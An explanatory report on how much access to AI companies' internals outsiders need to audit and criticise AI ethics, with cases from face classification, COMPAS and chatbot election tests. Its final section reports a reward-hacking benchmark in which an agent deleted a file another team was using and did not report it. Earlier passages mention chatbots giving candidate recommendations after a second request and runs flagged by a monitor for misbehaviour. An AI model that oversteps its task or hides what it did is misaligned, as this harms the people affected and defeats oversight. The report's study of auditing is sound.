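# Access to AI companies' internals as a condition for public criticism and improvement of AI ethics

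## What are an AI company's internals, and who could be shown them?

Companies that build large AI systems know a great deal about them that users cannot find out. People in AI ethics, the field that asks what AI systems and their makers ought to do, disagree about how much of that knowledge outsiders need before they can properly criticise the way a system treats people and get it changed. The dispute also affects audits, which are systematic checks of an AI system or company against stated claims, expectations or rules. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved conflict in which auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing privacy and trade secrets (business information that the law protects because it is valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret).

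A convenient word for the thing in dispute is internals: whatever a company holds about its AI system that users cannot see.

### What the maker of a chatbot knows

The American company OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. People who use the model through OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, see its answers, but OpenAI also knows, among other things, what it was trained on. The training data consists of text, images, sound and video, and EU law requires OpenAI to publish a summary of it. The seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the top bracket on the form, and names one dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. It confirms that OpenAI obtained private datasets from third parties, "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", but lists none of them. Under the heading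 for the most relevant domain names, it gives kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, but no addresses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, is far longer, but its section on data and training has one sentence about the data.

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, produced by training, that determines how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. Some companies publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, but OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-6 Astra private. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input.

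ChatGPT includes more than this model. The company can place a system prompt before the user's first message, giving standing instructions about tone, topics and limits. Separate programs called filters check the system's inputs and outputs and can block them. The company also makes guesses about the user. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies stricter limits when someone is known or predicted to be under 18, and refuses more when the company has flagged someone as potentially high-risk. Logs record what users asked and what the system answered and did. The internals also include the code that trained the model and now runs it.

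A company's internals also include the results of its own tests. In one test, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks taken from OpenAI staff, and an automated monitor flagged 34 of the runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model. OpenAI published those totals and summaries of a few cases, but not the tasks themselves. Finally, internals include records of who decided what. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of thing that a company could open to an auditor, including model weights, board minutes, approval emails and casual conversations with employees.

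These internals may be spread across more than one company. A bank that builds its help desk on an OpenAI model writes its own system prompt and keeps its own logs. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore argues that the model's maker should disclose whom it supplies the model to, and that the company deploying it to users should disclose, with due care, who those users are and how it personalises the answers.

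### Four types of access and one worry

Suppose someone suspects that ChatGPT gives women and men different help with the same request. This is worth testing because ChatGPT can store a user's name, and a first name usually suggests a gender. The type of access a tester has determines what they can find out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four types.

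Black-box access lets a tester send inputs to a system and see only its outputs. For example, she can tell a chatbot that her name is Melissa and ask a question, then ask the same question as Anthony, repeating both many times because the answers vary from run to run. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car. Such tests show how the actual product behaves, but they can miss problems if the tester doesn't choose the right questions. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study by OpenAI staff, describe a request for 5 projects in "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of education and engineering answers shifted with the user's name. The difference vanished when the researchers changed "5" to "some", so a tester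 who had used only that wording would have missed it.

Grey-box access adds some inner signals, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. A tester can then see that "engineering" is slightly more likely after Anthony than after Melissa without counting answers over hundreds of runs, even if the difference is too small to show in a few dozen replies. Brundage and colleagues also class the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, as grey-box, and a mention of the user's gender there would be a useful clue.

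White-box access means being able to inspect or run the model itself, including its weights and activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander differently to conservatives and liberals. The auditor trains a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do it, the model probably does not represent the difference, which is stronger evidence of equal treatment than many matching answers. The same test works for names, but a classifier that succeeds shows only that the information is present, as one would expect in a chatbot that greets people by name. The auditor would need further experiments to find out whether that information changes the help people get.

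Even the full weights leave out the systems around the model. If the program that predicts which users are under 18 misjudged one group of adults more often than another, that group would more often get the stricter answers meant for minors, and an auditor could study GPT-6 Astra's weights without noticing.

Outside-the-box access is access to material about how a company made the system and how people use it, such as code, data, documents, logs and staff. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group's judgments shaped the model also knows which biases to look for. Eloundou and colleagues had logs, which show what users really ask. They took the first messages of stored chats, generated answers under different names, and used a language model to judge whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was below 0.1% across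 random English requests, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on requests to write a story. The researchers also had unfinished versions of the models, which showed that the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times larger before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training.

The chats are private, so outsiders can copy the method but cannot rerun the study on the same material, and they have to trust OpenAI's 0.1% figure for its own product. OpenAI's staff could have examined the weights but compared outputs instead. Their advantage over outsiders was access to the logs and the unfinished models, which suggests that the weights may not be the most valuable internals to see.

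Documents can also expose a company's decisions. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed began to give emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", and the company's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the choice or drop it. They also warn that the same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so documents alone cannot show how the finished system treats a particular person.

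Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in grey-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, since anyone can download an open-weight model and still know almost nothing about its training data. Definitions also vary. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, whereas Cen and Alur include source code and the training procedure but usually not the data, so two "white-box audits" may rely on quite different evidence.

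### What disclosure cannot clear up

If OpenAI published all of this tomorrow, much of it would still be hard to understand. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is deliberate secrecy. Companies and governments hide how a system works to keep a competitive advantage, or to stop people such as spammers from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code and would not understand an algorithm even if they could see it. The third is the complexity of machine learning itself. A learning system forms its own rules by adjusting many small weights at once, and those rules need not resemble reasoning a person could follow. Burrell showed this with simple programs, including a spam filter.

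Disclosure removes only one source of opacity, deliberate secrecy. If GPT-6 Astra's weights were published, most of ChatGPT's users would learn nothing from them, and an expert would not learn why Melissa got the answer she got. Casper and colleagues, who favour deep access, concede that a thorough analysis of how large models compute their answers is still an open challenge. The other two sources need different remedies. Experts can examine the internals on the public's behalf, and research can make models easier to interpret. Both remedies require the company to disclose its internals first, at least to the people who will examine them.

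### Who could be shown what

A company can disclose information about its internals publicly, for example in a system card, which makes it available to any critic but also to competitors and attackers. The other options are forms of confidential reporting, in which the company gives information only to recipients that it chooses or the law specifies.

Vetted researchers are one such group. Cen and Alur cite the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, which gives researchers special access to data and systems so they can look for things regulators may not think to check. Auditors hired by the company are another group, and a contract fixes what they examine. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI entitles outside evaluators to a minimum of black-box access, with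 limited information and little time. AEF-1, a standard for such evaluations, recommends giving them more, including system prompts, information about training and the company's earlier test results.

Regulators can demand internal material from a company, and courts can order it to give evidence to someone suing it. Journalists and non-profit groups have no such power. They rely on what they can learn from outside the company or what the company or an insider gives them, as when Fox News obtained an internal OpenAI report on political bias in ChatGPT.

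A single audit can give several of these audiences different amounts of detail. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the public gets a summary of the results. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for the most advanced AI companies, where the board and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and everyone else would receive a summarised or redacted version. The public would then see the conclusion without most of the evidence, and would have to judge whether the auditor was competent and independent. It also matters what each recipient can do with the findings because, as Diakopoulos (2026) stresses in *Auditing AI Behavior*, others must act on an audit's findings for anyone to be held to account.

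### The claim

This report examines the claim that public criticism and improvement of AI ethics require access to AI companies' internals. "AI ethics" covers both how a system treats people and how the company behind it makes decisions. The claim is hard to call true or false because it doesn't specify which internals are needed, who needs to see them, or for what purpose.

The purpose of access probably matters most. Someone may want to show that ChatGPT treats two groups differently, find the cause, decide whether anyone is to blame, or confirm that a repair worked. Diakopoulos argues that access has to match the question. Black-box tests may be enough to reveal a difference in treatment. Blame often depends on intent, and Cen and Alur observe that an auditor can't learn intent from a trained model, so an inquiry into blame needs documents and staff. A usable version of the claim therefore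 has to specify who needs which internals, and for what purpose. Evidence that every citizen needs the weights in order to object to a chatbot's answers, for example, may have no bearing on whether some independent body needs the test records in order to confirm a fix.

Saying that criticism "requires" access also means that the criticism would fail, or fall badly short, without it, not just that access makes criticism easier or sharper. Improvement needs a separate test, because the company can already see its own internals and is usually the only party able to change a closed system. The test is whether the company would act differently if someone else could see its internals too.

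## Why might criticism of AI ethics depend on seeing inside?

People who want access to AI companies' internals usually rely on an argument of roughly this form:

1. To criticise an AI system properly, people must know what it does, why it does it and who decided that it should.
2. The system's outputs show only what it does, and they show that incompletely.
3. The company holds the rest of this knowledge in its internals.
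4. Critics therefore need access to the company's internals.

This argument covers only criticism. An argument about improvement also needs the premise that a company will treat people better if outsiders can see enough to notice when it treats them badly.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) distinguishes explaining why an act happened by its causes from explaining it by the reasons of whoever acted. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a medicine, the cause may be a filter or something the model learned in training, and the reason may be that managers feared a lawsuit. An engineer would look for the cause in the filters and the weights, while a journalist would look for the reason in emails and meeting notes. Most objections to the argument are much stronger against the demand for causes than against the demand for reasons.

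### Secrecy as a form of power

In *The Black Box Society*, the legal scholar Pasquale (2015) wrote about credit scores, search engines and banks, before chatbots became common. Companies in these businesses collect intimate details about people while hiding their own methods, which Pasquale compares to a one-way mirror. On this view, scrutinising others while escaping scrutiny is a major form of power. Laws on privacy, trade secrets and freedom of information determine much of what the public can find out about a company, and Pasquale asks who benefits from them.

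One of Pasquale's examples is Google's video search, where YouTube, which Google owns, consistently ranked above other video sites. Google's defenders could call that an honest judgement of quality and its critics could call it self-serving, and Pasquale thinks nobody can tell who is right while the algorithm stays secret. That seems slightly too strong. Anyone could see the ranking, and a researcher could have asked people to rate the videos without telling them which site each came from. If the raters had preferred the rivals' videos, critics would have had a good complaint whatever Google intended. The secrecy hid evidence of Google's motive, which critics do need if they want to accuse it of bad faith.

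Access alone would not satisfy Pasquale, who describes three ways of keeping a black box closed. Companies can lock information away, legally bind people to silence, or bury an investigator in material, for example by answering a request with 30 million pages. A right of access addresses the first two but may encourage the third. Pasquale therefore treats transparency as a step towards intelligibility, and wants regulators to limit complexity when companies use it to defeat disclosure rules and it adds little efficiency. It is hard to see how a regulator would apply this to a large language model, since much of the model's usefulness depends on its complexity.

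Pasquale also gives a reason to expect access to improve companies' conduct. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once said the company's policy was to go right up to "the creepy line" without crossing it. Pasquale suspects that Silicon Valley's leaders mostly want to avoid being caught crossing it, and expects secrecy to embolden them. This is a plausible guess about their motives, but it doesn't establish how they would behave if outsiders could see in.

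### The duty to explain

Lazar argues on democratic grounds that when some people can shape the prospects and choices of others, who cannot do the same in return, their power is in tension with freedom, equality and collective self-government. Using the power for good ends does not fully remove the problem. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to be in charge. Lazar adds a publicity requirement that any reasonably competent member of the community be able to find out whether those who govern it meet these standards. The powerful must be able to explain their decisions for people to find this out.

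In one of Lazar's examples, a town decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders a resident to pick up some rubbish. The stranger may be a constable, but the resident has no way to check. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

The Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to send thousands of debt notices to people it judged to have been overpaid benefits. A class action later revealed that the system relied on averaging people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it "had no business applying". A recipient could dispute a single debt without knowing about the averaging, but could hardly have challenged the method. Lazar argues more generally that building such a system involves many small value judgements, and that people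 who look only at its outputs will not notice most of them.

Most of the explanations Lazar wants are not technical. They cover the rules a system applies, the data behind it, whether a slightly different design would have produced different decisions, and who made the choices. Some of this requires no access, since an outsider can often test whether changing only a person's race changes the decision. For the rest, Lazar's argument supports outside-the-box access far more than a right to inspect weights. The powerful also owe their explanations mainly to the political community, not only to the individuals a decision affects, so a company could sometimes meet this duty by explaining itself to the public's representatives.

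A duty to explain decisions doesn't by itself require a company to grant access, because the company could explain them truthfully without showing anyone its internal files. The first duty supports the second only if people have good reason not to take the company's word. Lazar thinks they do, because the interests of those who run these systems often differ from the public's. That people have good reason for distrust is probably the most important unstated premise in the case for access.

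Lazar counts a chatbot's decisions about which requests to refuse as governing, because they set and enforce norms for its users. One might doubt that an AI company governs anyone, since users accept the terms of service. Lazar replies that consent has moral force only where people have a reasonable alternative, and that staying out of digital life is too burdensome to be one. This reply is weaker for chatbots than for the internet as a whole, because someone who dislikes one company's rules can try another's product, but it is stronger for someone whose bank or employer chose the model.

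### Does looking inside bring understanding?

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that access to a system does not necessarily lead to knowledge of it. They say calls for transparency assume that observing a system produces insight, and that insight gives people the knowledge to govern it. They list ten ways this can fail. For instance, when Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could not say precisely where the fault lay, although they had total access to the design. If a system keeps changing, its code and data give only a snapshot. Disclosure may also achieve nothing if the company it exposes is powerful enough to ignore it. Ananny and Crawford would rather people examined how a system's software, staff, users and institutions work together than looked inside any one part.

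In ordinary software, too, a flaw can go unnoticed even when anyone can read the code. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered the publicly available OpenSSL code in 2011. Hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on that code and thousands of skilled computer scientists worked with it, yet it took about two and a half years for anyone to identify the flaw. Critics of an AI system face a further difficulty because they often disagree about what would count as a fault, whereas everyone agreed about what the OpenSSL code should do.

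These cases show that access does not guarantee understanding, but critics may still need it. Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code, and their own proposal probably requires access to more of a company's internals. To look across ChatGPT as they propose, a researcher would want to know how OpenAI's staff, filters, policies and earlier models fit together, and OpenAI holds most of the records.

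The photo app is a harder case for the argument because it counts against the premise that the company has whatever information its outputs leave out. Google's engineers couldn't have shared an explanation for the label because they didn't have one. Critics didn't need one either, since the label was offensive whatever had caused it, and anyone who saw it could object.

### Is source code the right thing to ask for?

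*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for showing that a process is fair. It is insufficient because even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. Machine learning makes this harder, because the code shows how the system learned but not the rule it arrived at. If the rule were published too, a person picked for a tax audit may still wonder whether the rule or an official selected them.

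In a post for LSE, one of the paper's authors gives the example of a computerised lottery. An expert can confirm from the code that the program chooses at random. But the randomness may come from the time of day, network traffic or mouse movements, which a later reviewer cannot recreate. Nobody could then confirm that the right person won, even with all the code.

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is unnecessary because designers can use cryptography to prove that a system applied the announced rules in every case, a property they call procedural regularity. Similar methods could show that a lender's system ignored applicants' race. A critic could then check the claim without seeing the code or anyone's private data.

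The objection is sound about code, but code is only one of the things a company holds. The lottery's operator could have kept a record of its random inputs but didn't, so the example is a good argument for better records. The cryptographic proofs can show that a company followed a rule consistently, but as Kroll and colleagues concede, that does not make the rule good policy. A bank could prove that it applied a cruel rule to every customer alike. Much of AI ethics is argument about whether a rule is good, and to judge that, a critic has to know the rule and the company's reasons for it.

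The paper also warns that openness can help people game a system, as when tax cheats learn what triggers an audit. Lazar answers that representatives can hear the explanation in a secure setting, as elected politicians might when a military explains how it uses AI. This answer works only if the public doesn't see those details.

### Who can judge what a company discloses?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts the value of disclosure more generally. In O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, she observes that transparency only puts material in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, understand or assess it. She argues that people need evidence that lets them trust only the trustworthy, and that providing it takes real communication. She does not want companies simply to win more trust, because trust can be misplaced,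 as it was by the investors whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff cheated.

Medical consent forms show how disclosure can fail. O'Neill's *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) describes patients who sign complicated forms they cannot understand. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but the patient might have trusted the doctor more after a short, honest account of the treatment. A long safety report on a chatbot could fail its readers in much the same way.

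Disclosure can also make the evidence less reliable. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) develops O'Neill's argument that people who must justify expert work to the public hide their actual reasons and invent others. Engineers who expect to see their emails in a newspaper may stop writing down their reasons, which would make it harder to learn why a company did something. O'Neill's *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) notes that schools have reason to choose easier exams when the government ranks them by exam results. An AI company that must publish a bias score would have a similar reason to train its model for that one test.

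O'Neill's historical evidence is less convincing. In 2009 she argued that trust had fallen during decades of growing accountability, but in 2017 she said polls showed little change in trust in recent years. Her point about the audience doesn't depend on whether trust has fallen.

Experts could judge AI companies on the public's behalf, and a single document that one of them has understood well may be enough to support an objection. *Transparent to whom* (2018) similarly concludes that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience. But the public must then judge the experts. *Beyond transparency* objects to disclosure partly because it leaves citizens dependent on AI experts, and O'Neill rejects a split in which professionals get the audit and everyone else gets public relations. Whoever examines a company for the public would therefore have to report some evidence that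 an ordinary reader can weigh, such as what the examiners asked to see and what the company refused to show them.

### Medicines and company accounts

Medicine seems to show that people can do without an explanation. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed that it did. Lazar discusses a version of this point from the bioethicist Alex John London, that most people would choose a mysterious treatment over one doctors can explain if the mysterious one had better results.

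Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages that many uses of AI lack: researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same outcome. For example, when an algorithm predicts that a defendant will reoffend and a judge keeps him in jail, nobody can find out what he would have done if released. Lazar also thinks the objection goes too far, because the same reasoning would excuse a wise dictator who never explained anything.

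For some questions about chatbots, though, trials work very well. Swapping names at random, as in the test with Melissa and Anthony, is a randomised trial that hurts nobody. If the answers for women are worse, the tester can make a serious criticism without a theory of what happened in the weights. The medical analogy holds in this case, and it counts against demanding a causal explanation.

The analogy with drug trials gives much less support to secrecy. A trial protects patients only if somebody sees all the results, and Pasquale notes that lawsuits have exposed drug companies which published their most favourable studies and hid others that raised serious safety concerns. An AI company that published only its favourable test results would be doing the same. The analogy also assumes that the product stays the same after approval, as a pill does, but a company can change a chatbot's instructions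 overnight. Critics would therefore need either to repeat their tests or to know when something had changed.

Company accounts suggest a different arrangement, in which the public gets some of the benefits of access without having access itself. An auditor reads a firm's ledgers and publishes an opinion. Investors, who do not read the ledgers, use that opinion as indirect evidence of whether to trust the firm. Managers also know that a bad opinion will harm them. In O'Neill's terms, a good audit both encourages trustworthy conduct and helps outsiders to recognise it.

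Accounting is not a very reassuring model, however. O'Neill mentions the auditors of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Pasquale quotes former members of the board that sets American accounting standards, who said five years after the financial crisis that they did not trust banks' accounts. Accountants at least have detailed rules about what counts as a profit or a debt. An AI auditor has to choose which expectations to apply, and Diakopoulos lists ethical principles, standards bodies and regulations among the possible sources, which may well conflict. He also cites a warning that audits cannot capture some of AI's effects on society. Even if an auditor told the public that OpenAI had followed its own policy on political bias, people who think the policy is wrong would still need to read it and hear the reasons for it.

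### Which premises survive

The premise that people must know what a system does, why and on whose decision in order to criticise it is too strong. Someone who shows that a chatbot gives women worse advice has criticised it properly, even without knowing the cause. The premise holds when the target is the company's conduct, since blame often depends on intent. None of the critics gives much reason to doubt that outputs are an incomplete guide. The company holds most of the evidence about its reasons and decisions, but it may not know the causes of its model's behaviour any better than its critics do. This supports only the narrower conclusion that some competent and independent people need to see the documents, records and test results that bear on the company's choices. Not every critic needs this access, and few need the weights.

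To improve a model's ethics, the company has to know what is wrong. Critics without access can sometimes help by reporting a bad answer the company had overlooked. But knowing the cause matters more for improvement than for criticism, since an engineer who doesn't know why a model misbehaves may hide the problem without fixing it. Giving outsiders access helps mainly by putting pressure on a company that would rather do nothing, or by letting someone check a fix that can't be confirmed from outputs alone. The argument that access leads to improvement therefore assumes that visibility changes companies' behaviour. Pasquale expects that it would, Ananny and Crawford point to companies that can ignore exposure, and O'Neill warns that the wrong kind of scrutiny can make conduct worse. Settling this disagreement takes evidence from real cases of how companies behave.

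## How far can outsiders get without the company's help?

People outside AI companies have found serious faults in AI systems with no more access than a customer has, and sometimes with less. Their record is therefore a fair test of the claim that the public needs access to companies' internals to criticize and improve AI ethics. The companies' replies matter as much as the findings, because they show what a company can still dispute when only it knows how its system works.

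### How a black-box audit works

An auditor starts with a claim that a test could show to be false. She can check whether a chatbot suggests lower opening salaries to women than to men with the same job offer, but "the chatbot is sexist" is too vague to test.

She then writes matched inputs, requests that differ only in what she wants to test. Names are a convenient way to vary gender, but Melissa and Anthony may also suggest different ages or social classes, so she needs many names for each gender. She sends every request several times, in random order and in a fresh conversation each time, and records the date and model version. If the answers are prose rather than numbers, she needs raters to score them without knowing which name was in each request.

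Finally, she works out how much of the difference could be chance. Suppose the suggested salaries have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $10,000, and the average for women's names is $2,000 lower. With 200 answers per group, the standard error of the difference is $10,000 × √(2/200), or $1,000, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to $4,000. With 800 answers per group, the standard error halves and the range narrows to between $1,000 and $3,000.

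Rare faults take far more testing to measure. An auditor who runs n tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, so after 300 clean tests the rate could still be close to 1%. OpenAI's own study found harmful gender stereotypes in responses to fewer than 0.1% of ordinary requests. To confirm that figure, an outsider would need about 3,000 pairs of answers with no failures, and the requests would have to resemble what people ask ChatGPT, which OpenAI knows from its logs.

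Diakopoulos also lists data donation, in which real users give auditors records of what a system showed them, so the auditors don't have to send it requests themselves. These records are better evidence of people's actual experience than results from simulated users, but the auditors can't control the inputs.

### Three programs that classify faces

In *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the best-known black-box audits, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The companies sold these programs as online services, so anyone could send in a picture and get a label back.

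Most of the difficulty was finding suitable pictures. In the standard test sets, about four-fifths or more of the faces had lighter skin, so a program could score well overall while failing badly on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by skin type and gender. The three programs were right between 88% and 94% of the time overall. None was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women Microsoft's program was wrong 20.8% of the time, Megvii's 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. With roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the set, the margin of error is five or six percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

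Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which included people with both lighter and darker skin, because a company could have blamed the errors on the African portraits being worse photographs. The programs still did worst on darker-skinned women.

This was a valid criticism made without access to the companies' internals, and a repeat audit later measured how the companies had responded. The study couldn't establish the cause. Unrepresentative training data was the obvious explanation, but only the companies could check what their systems had been trained on.

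### A score that predicts reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica reported on the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters got the scores through a public records request and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 24% of white defendants.

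Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because it meant much the same thing for both groups. Of the people it rated medium or high, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. Both sets of figures are correct, and they come from the same data. They are easier to reconcile as counts:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
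| Reoffended | 514 | 394 |
| Medium or high score | 588 | 349 |
| Medium or high score, and reoffended | 370 | 206 |
| Medium or high score, but did not reoffend | 218 | 143 |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended (Northpointe's measure) | 63% | 59% |
| Share of those who did not reoffend who had a medium or high score (ProPublica's measure) | 45% | 24% |

A larger share of the Black defendants than of the white defendants in the data reoffended, at least as measured by new charges. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot meet both sides' standards of fairness at once. Publishing the COMPAS formula would not settle which standard matters more, because that is a moral question.

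The score's secrecy affected a different part of ProPublica's case. ProPublica fitted a statistical model and concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after allowing for age, gender, past crimes and future reoffending. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker disputed this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They tried to reconstruct the formula from the same public data and found that the score seemed to fall with age along a curve, which ProPublica's model had not allowed for. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so handling age wrongly can make some of its effect look like an effect of race. They found no clear sign that the COMPAS score depended on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

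They could not be sure either, because the tool can use up to 137 answers about a person and they had only some of them. Their main complaint was that nobody should have to argue about how the formula treats age, since anyone could check if it were public. They also found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores, which might reflect data entry mistakes. A defendant has little chance of proving that such a mistake matters when the weights are secret. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court nevertheless let judges use the score.

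Rudin, Wang and Coker make a good case for publishing the formula, but a smaller concession would also have helped. ProPublica had less than black-box access, because it had a list of past scores but couldn't submit cases of its own. If Northpointe had let reporters score invented defendants who differed only in age, they could have spent an afternoon plotting how the score changed with age. Enough queries reveal nearly everything about a small formula like this one, but not about a large language model.

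### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

The same methods work on chatbots. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports on 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as their questions, an easy way to approximate what voters ask without seeing a company's logs.

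In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled someone into missing a deadline, for example. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were faulty, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When the researchers asked some of the same questions in English and Spanish, the services failed to answer 32% of the Spanish versions and 14% of the English ones. Any voter can understand these criticisms, and a reader can check a registration deadline on a state website.

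The error rate an audit finds depends on what the auditor counts as a fault. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated, and "incomplete" is a much looser standard than "wrong". An error rate also needs a baseline. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and the reporters also tested search engines because people would otherwise use those.

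Anthropic, which makes Claude, questioned the voting test's method when McQue reported on the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of their work through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use a model. Requests sent through an API can bypass the instructions and filters that a company adds to its own chatbot. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

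Anthropic had a fair point in general. Testers of five AI models in early 2024 also used developer interfaces, and they conceded in Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that a majority of testers rated about half of the models' answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 wrote that Californians could vote by text message, which is wrong whatever interface produced it. But readers can't tell how well the overall result reflects what voters were seeing.

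An outsider may therefore not know which configuration she is testing. She can read any instructions a company publishes, but she can't see which filters acted on a particular answer. There may not even be a single configuration. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research by three academics who think it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Running the same questions through both interfaces, as the nonprofit did, is a good partial solution because it shows whether the difference matters, even if nobody knows the cause. Anthropic's reply that safeguards "may not" have been active casts doubt on the finding but gives nobody a way to settle the matter. The company could presumably have said which safeguards were missing and how much they changed the answers.

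NPR reporters also tested five chatbots by posing as three New York voters and asking whom to vote for. All five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that the experiment did not represent how most people use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that during one week in September, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. NPR showed that the chatbots' rule against recommending candidates could fail, but it could not measure how often the rule failed for real voters, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figure.

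Diakopoulos observes that a company has less room to contest an audit when it can find less fault with the method. Deeper access would help, but auditors can also make their findings much harder to contest by using the ordinary public product and publishing the questions they asked.

### Comparing how often AI agents cheat

Outsiders can also test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the job. In one case from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team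 was still using and finished without reporting this.

Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 such scenarios, running each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is larger than any plausible margin of error.

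A buyer choosing an agent could use this result without knowing how the companies trained their models, and a company near the bottom would struggle to claim that its product is typical. Most public evidence about the safety of AI models comes from their developers, so a common test run by someone else is useful even when it only confirms what a developer has published. The test doesn't show why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats so much more than Google's newer Gemini 4 models, whose rates range from 8.0% to 19.5%.

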